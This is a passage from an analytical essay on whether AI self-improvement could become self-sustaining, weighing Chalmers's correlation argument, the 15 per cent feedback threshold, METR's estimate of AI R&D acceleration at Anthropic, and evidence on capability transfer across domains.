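Chan and colleagues note that large training runs currently last three months or more, which sets a minimum length for some generations. Developers can improve a finished model repeatedly without retraining it, and more efficient training would shorten the runs, but nobody knows how much either method can help.

Experiments may be a tighter constraint than training time. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used 90 per cent of its research computing power in 2024 for experiments and 10 per cent for final training runs. Even a million AI researchers would make little progress without chips to test their ideas on. The limited data suggest that a software-only explosion is impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient algorithms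 would not help in that case, because they would reduce the computing power needed for experiments and training runs by the same factor, and the best use of the freed computing power would be larger training runs, which need larger experiments. It is unclear whether experiments have to grow in this way, since researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small trials.

Some software improvements also help only with more hardware. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, brings much smaller gains at low levels of training compute than at high levels. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme case with the formula *C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, where *C* is capability, *A* the quality of the algorithms and *T* the computing power for training. Better algorithms raise capability until *A* equals *T*. After that, capability stays at *T*² unless *T* increases.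 If real progress is at all like this, an estimate of r from a period of rapid hardware growth is weak evidence about r in a period without such growth.

### The 15 per cent threshold

Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out whether the feedback loop is already strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, meaning AI progress that speeds up with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, and follow a gain once around the loop:

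1. Past data suggest that multiplying algorithmic efficiency by about 2.7 (the mathematical constant *e*) adds about 6.5 points of capability.
2. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, so the return to research effort is about 1. Multiplying efficiency by another 2.7 therefore takes 2.7 times as much research effort.
3. The 6.5 points have to supply that extra effort. Each point must then raise research productivity by about 1/6.5, or 15 per cent.

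For comparison, they estimated how much each point has added to output so far. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's employees have since reported that AI multiplies their output by four. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, compounded. At 15 per cent a point, the increase would have been more than ninefold.

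The 9 per cent figure is a rough calculation based on people's opinions. According to The Decoder, the fourfold figure was the median answer in a March 2026 survey of 130 Anthropic employees about the model Mythos Preview, and the company thinks the real figure is lower. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. If AI had only doubled output, each point would have added about 4 per cent.

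The threshold is also uncertain because it depends on r. If r is 1.89, the central estimate for language models, the threshold falls to about 8 per cent, and the 9 per cent exceeds it. If r is 0.83, as in computer chess, the threshold rises to about 19 per cent. The 9 per cent is also an average over more than a year, and the figure was probably higher towards the end of that period, since AI systems have become much more useful for research. Chan and colleagues conclude that AI has not yet reached the threshold but that newer systems are probably approaching it. That is a reasonable reading of the central figures, though the margin of error is larger than the gap between 9 and 15 per cent.

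### METR's assessment of Anthropic

More direct evidence came in November 2026 from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central estimate as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

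*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes METR's view of what caused the current acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it, and tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of it to AI assistance. Other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. The acceleration estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also judged it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for these risks.

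These findings are strong evidence that AI speeds up AI research, the first half of the feedback loop, but they do not yet show that the loop sustains itself. If an AI assistant doubled every researcher's output and then never improved, progress would run at twice its former pace for a while, with AI responsible for all the increase, and would then slow as ideas became harder to find. Self-sustaining acceleration requires each gain in capability to add enough research to produce a larger gain next time, even if the company hires nobody and buys no more chips. Ruling out faster growth in training compute removes only one outside input. Companies have also been adding staff and using far more computing power to run AI systems on their own research. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding assistance had grown a hundredfold in six months.

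To distinguish a one-off boost from a compounding loop, researchers would have to measure how much each new model adds to research while staff and computing power stay the same. Cunningham and colleagues suggest doing this with randomized trials, and ask companies to publish how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems. They found no public data on how much goes to running AI systems. METR saw more evidence than any other outsider has reported on, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR considered most informative. Even people who had seen that evidence found several plausible interpretations for much of it.

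## Correlation obstacles and the abilities people care about

METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before applies to well-specified tasks. Even if progress on such tasks became self-sustaining and programming ability, one of Chalmers's candidates for G, exploded, other abilities would not necessarily explode too. Chalmers observed that people care about a singularity because particular capacities might explode, and his examples include science, philosophy, weapon-making, world conquest, peacemaking and happiness. He noted that many of these, perhaps most, do not amplify themselves, so they can explode only if they rise with a capacity that does amplify itself.

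Science, peacemaking, wisdom and happiness could each lag behind programming for a different reason. A programmer can test a program in seconds, but a biologist may wait years for the result of a drug trial. A peacemaker needs the consent of people on both sides, who may trust a mediator less if it is far cleverer than they are. Designers have no agreed test for whether the latest system is wiser than the one before. Happiness is not skill at a task. Chalmers thought the correlation more plausible for science than for happiness, and suggested that a measure of intelligence might correlate more strongly with calculation than with wisdom.

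Chalmers accepted that correlations among human abilities need not hold among machines, so human psychology is of little help here. The psychologist Steven Pinker goes further in a comment that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson published on his blog. Pinker defends the general factor *g* as a way to study differences between people, but considers it "completely irrelevant to AI".

### Loose tracking

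After Chalmers presented the argument in 2009, a listener complained on the blog Rationally Speaking (2009) that he had linked an unspecified quantity G to unspecified abilities through an "equally unspecified mathematical mapping function". The article that followed in 2010 supplied a condition on the function. Between G and G′ Chalmers needed strict tracking, where every gain brings at least a proportionate gain. Between G and H he asked for much less. G loosely tracks H in a class of systems if

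for every level *y* of H there is a level *x* of G such that every system in the class with G above *x* has H above *y*.

The class must contain systems with G above *x*, or the condition would hold trivially. For any level of scientific ability, however high, some level of programming ability must guarantee it. H could stay flat for fifty generations, or even fall for a while, and still meet the condition.

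Two formulas show what the condition excludes and what it allows. In both, G and H equal 1 for humans, and G rises by 10 per cent per generation.

| G | Generations needed | H if H = 2 − 1/G | H if H = 1 + log₁₀ G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 25 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 100 | 49 | 1.99 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 73 | 1.999 | 4 |
| 10^99 | 2,392 | just under 2 | 100 |

If scientific ability H equals 2 − 1/G, where G is programming ability, then H stays below 2 even as G explodes. Scientific ability therefore never doubles, and the condition fails for *y* = 2 and every larger value.

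With H = 1 + log₁₀ G, H passes any level *y* once G exceeds 10^(*y* − 1), so G loosely tracks H. But each tenfold rise in G adds only 1 to H, and a hundredfold rise in H takes about 2,392 generations. At one generation a month, that is 199 years, far too long to count as "soon after". Chalmers's conclusion that H will explode along with G therefore guarantees only that H eventually passes every level. Predicting when requires the rate at which H follows G, which the definition doesn't specify.

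The choice of scale also matters more here than Chalmers's formal definitions suggest. For him, a number measures a capacity if it ranks systems correctly, and G tracks a capacity if it tracks some measure of it. In the first formula, G equals 1/(2 − H). This number ranks systems in the same order as H, provided that no system of any other kind reaches an H of 2, so it also counts as a measure of scientific ability. By Chalmers's definition, then, G tracks scientific ability even in the case that was meant to fail. He mentions in passing that one might also require degrees of the measure to correspond to degrees of the capacity. He has to add that requirement for his argument to work, because without it the correlation premise excludes very little.

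### One class of systems, or an indirect route

Chalmers had two replies to the worry that H might not increase with G. One is that the correlation only needs to hold within a single class of systems, not across all systems or even all those people might create. If it does, repeatedly creating systems in that class will raise H.

This is correct, but the class has to be the one in which G amplifies itself. Human abilities would probably stay together best in brain emulations, because a copy of a scientist's brain would keep the scientific judgement along with everything else. But Chalmers doubted that better copying could take emulations beyond the human level. A system trained only to write AI software might improve much faster but gain few other abilities. Developers racing each other will tend to choose a class for how fast it improves.

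The other reply is that it is enough for G to correlate with H′, the highest level of H that a system can give to something it creates. H′ can exceed the creator's own level of H. The engineers who built Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could not have beaten him themselves. Chalmers's own example was happiness. He did not find it especially plausible that better designers are happier, but thought it somewhat more plausible that they are better at creating happy systems. Those systems could be part of the main line of descent or "offshoots" from it.

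The main advantage of this route is that it has to work only once. A line of designers could improve only at programming for seventy generations, and the last could then build an AI scientist. But that designer has to know what to aim for. The designer of a wise system would have no measure of progress like the wins that Deep Blue's engineers could count in test games. The designer of a scientist might need experimental results that programming can't supply.

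The designer must also choose to build such a system. Chalmers attached this proviso to his happiness example, and his definition of manifestation obstacles includes the case in which systems could create successors with more H but do not. The indirect route therefore turns part of the correlation obstacle into a motivational one, the kind he thought most likely to prevent a singularity. How much this matters depends on the ability. Companies would pay a great deal for an artificial scientist, so somebody would probably build one. It is less clear who would pay for a peacemaker that both sides of a war could trust, or for the happiness of the machines themselves. Once AI systems decide what to design, their values, rather than the market, determine what gets built.

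Chalmers considered the strength of these correlations a substantive open question, but suspected that enough capacities would rise together to make any explosion interesting. Such an explosion could still be unwelcome, because the capacity to create weapons may well correlate more strongly with programming ability than the capacity to make peace does.

### Understanding, bodies and culture

Several contributors to the 2012 symposium believed that machines would lack something essential to human intelligence. Awret reports that the neuroscientist Susan Greenfield considered consciousness crucial for values, understanding and "wisdom". The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen held that a brain is inseparable from its immediate environment, and that confining an AI to a virtual world would greatly reduce its abilities. The psychiatrist Chris Nunn argued that information depends intrinsically on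 context, which makes it harder to define intelligence well.

Chalmers summed up the missing factors as understanding, embodiment and culture. He answered that his argument never equated intelligence with information processing. Someone who thinks intelligence is understanding can replace "intelligence" with "understanding" in every premise. If embodiment and culture are crucial, designers can give an AI a robotic body and surround it with other intelligent systems, or simulate a brain's surroundings along with the brain. Heylighen had also suggested that a lack of values would slow an explosion, since values require a rich environment. Chalmers replied that an AI in a rich environment would not have this problem.

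These answers show that a machine could have the missing factors, but not that the factors would grow as the machine improved itself. Putting "understanding" into every premise makes it both G and H. This removes the correlation problem but requires a proportionality thesis for understanding, for which Chalmers gives no separate evidence. Learning through a body and a culture also takes time, because a robot that learns by living among people can learn only at the pace of their lives, however fast its hardware. A simulated society could run faster, but it might need extra computing resources, as Chalmers conceded, and it would have to be good enough to teach the right lessons.

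In *The Mystery of David Chalmers* (2012), the philosopher Daniel Dennett objected, as Chalmers reports it, that any measure of intelligence humans devise will be so centred on humans that it distorts what it is supposed to measure. Chalmers replied that such a measure would at least capture something people care about, so an explosion on that scale would still be enormously significant. He added that the argument might also hold on a less human-centred scale. The reply works well for H, which stands for whatever people care about, but less well for G, because being important to humans does not make an ability self-amplifying.

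### Narrow and broad capabilities

Cunningham and colleagues built a correlation obstacle into their model of AI progress, though they don't use Chalmers's term. They divide AI ability into a narrow capability, which helps improve algorithms, and a broad capability, which contributes to economic output but doesn't feed back into AI research. In their model, self-sustaining acceleration in algorithms therefore doesn't depend on broad capability, so algorithms could improve ever faster while the rest of the economy changed little.

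The pass-through is the percentage gain in broad capability from a 1 per cent gain in algorithmic efficiency. Economists call the percentage by which the pass-through changes with each 1 per cent gain in efficiency a superelasticity. For broad capability to accelerate also, the strength of the narrow feedback loop plus this superelasticity must exceed 1.

Suppose the loop has a strength of 1.2, so that algorithmic progress speeds up. If the pass-through is constant, the extra term is zero and broad capability grows faster and faster too. If the pass-through shrinks by 0.3 per cent with each 1 per cent gain, the total is 0.9. Each doubling of efficiency then makes algorithms improve about 15 per cent faster and broad capability about 7 per cent more slowly. If the pass-through starts at 0.5 and keeps shrinking at this rate, broad capability never exceeds about 5.3 times its starting level,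 however good the algorithms become, just as H never exceeds 2 when H = 2 − 1/G.

The pass-through might shrink if ordinary scaling let AI surpass humans at optimizing algorithms but a shortage of data limited it elsewhere. Cunningham and colleagues think acceleration in narrow capabilities is more likely than broad acceleration in the near term. Narrow acceleration would favour tasks whose results a computer can check, including software, games and mathematics, and messier fields could lag. They also say it might spread if a narrow system optimizing its benchmark scores discovered algorithms that learn from far fewer examples, since these would help in fields where data are scarce.

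Their best guess is that the extra term is close to zero for the ability that the Epoch Capabilities Index measures, because scores have risen steadily with the logarithm of computing power over many orders of magnitude. This is good evidence about benchmarks, but benchmarks mostly contain tasks that someone has found a way to score. Their comparison of 15 per cent with 9 per cent uses the same index, so it also can't show whether an acceleration is narrow or broad.

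Evidence from outside the benchmarks is mixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. Slow adoption could explain this as easily as narrow ability. They also cite a study that compared the decisions Claude models and human researchers made about AI research, a task that takes judgement as well as coding. Claude models released in 2025 did better than the humans half the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time in April 2026.

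The measured improvement is larger on paid work outside AI research. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, gave AI agents real freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of them. Anthropic (2026) reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3 per cent by November 2026. A pass threshold can exaggerate the speed of improvement, since a moderate gain may lift many projects over it at once. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI has improved only at tasks a computer can score.

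### Abilities that rise together

Across language models, scores on different tests tend to rise and fall together. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) analysed 591 models on 12 tests and found a strong general factor. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) found that three underlying dimensions account for about 97 per cent of the variation in standard benchmark scores. The number of dimensions is open to dispute. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell and colleagues, 2023) examined 29 models on 27 tasks and concluded that three separate factors, for reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling, fit the results better than one.

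We would expect a general factor even if no ability helped any other. Over a school year, pupils improve at both algebra and French, and pupils at good schools improve more at both, so the scores correlate strongly. But extra algebra lessons would not teach anyone French. Language models' abilities have a similar common cause, because training a larger model on more text of every kind improves most abilities at once. Ilić and Gignac found that models with more parameters scored higher on the general factor. We can infer little from such a correlation about what would happen if only programming improved.

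What automated researchers would work on seems important. If they found better general training methods, general training would remain a common cause of ability in science and programming, and the two could keep rising together without either driving the other. This would be Chalmers's indirect route, since the researchers would give their successors abilities they lacked themselves. If they mostly tuned models on problems that can be marked automatically, the common cause would weaken and past correlations would be a poor guide.

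To find out whether one ability drives another, researchers have to change the training in one domain and test the others. Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2024) did this in *To Code, or Not To Code?* by adding code to the text on which they trained small language models. Compared with training on text alone, adding code improved performance by up to 8.2 per cent on reasoning in ordinary language and up to 4.2 per cent on knowledge of the world, far less than the twelvefold improvement on programming.

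The evidence from training on mathematics is more mixed. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 openly available reasoning models and found that most of those that had improved in mathematics failed to transfer their gains to other fields. They then trained one model on mathematics alone, in two ways. Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, produced gains that transferred well, while training the model to imitate worked solutions often damaged its other abilities. Transfer therefore depends on the training method as well as the subject. Both experiments used models far less capable than those of late 2026.

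The newest models still have uneven abilities. Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The best five answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try, but averaged 86 per cent when they had to be right consistently over repeated attempts and slightly altered questions. Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, partly because the researchers built the questions from ones that some model had already failed. Better evidence of unevenness comes from letting models reason for longer, which helped only a little with images and much more with text. This comparison changes only the amount of reasoning and keeps the model the same, so it avoids the common cause that complicates the benchmark correlations.
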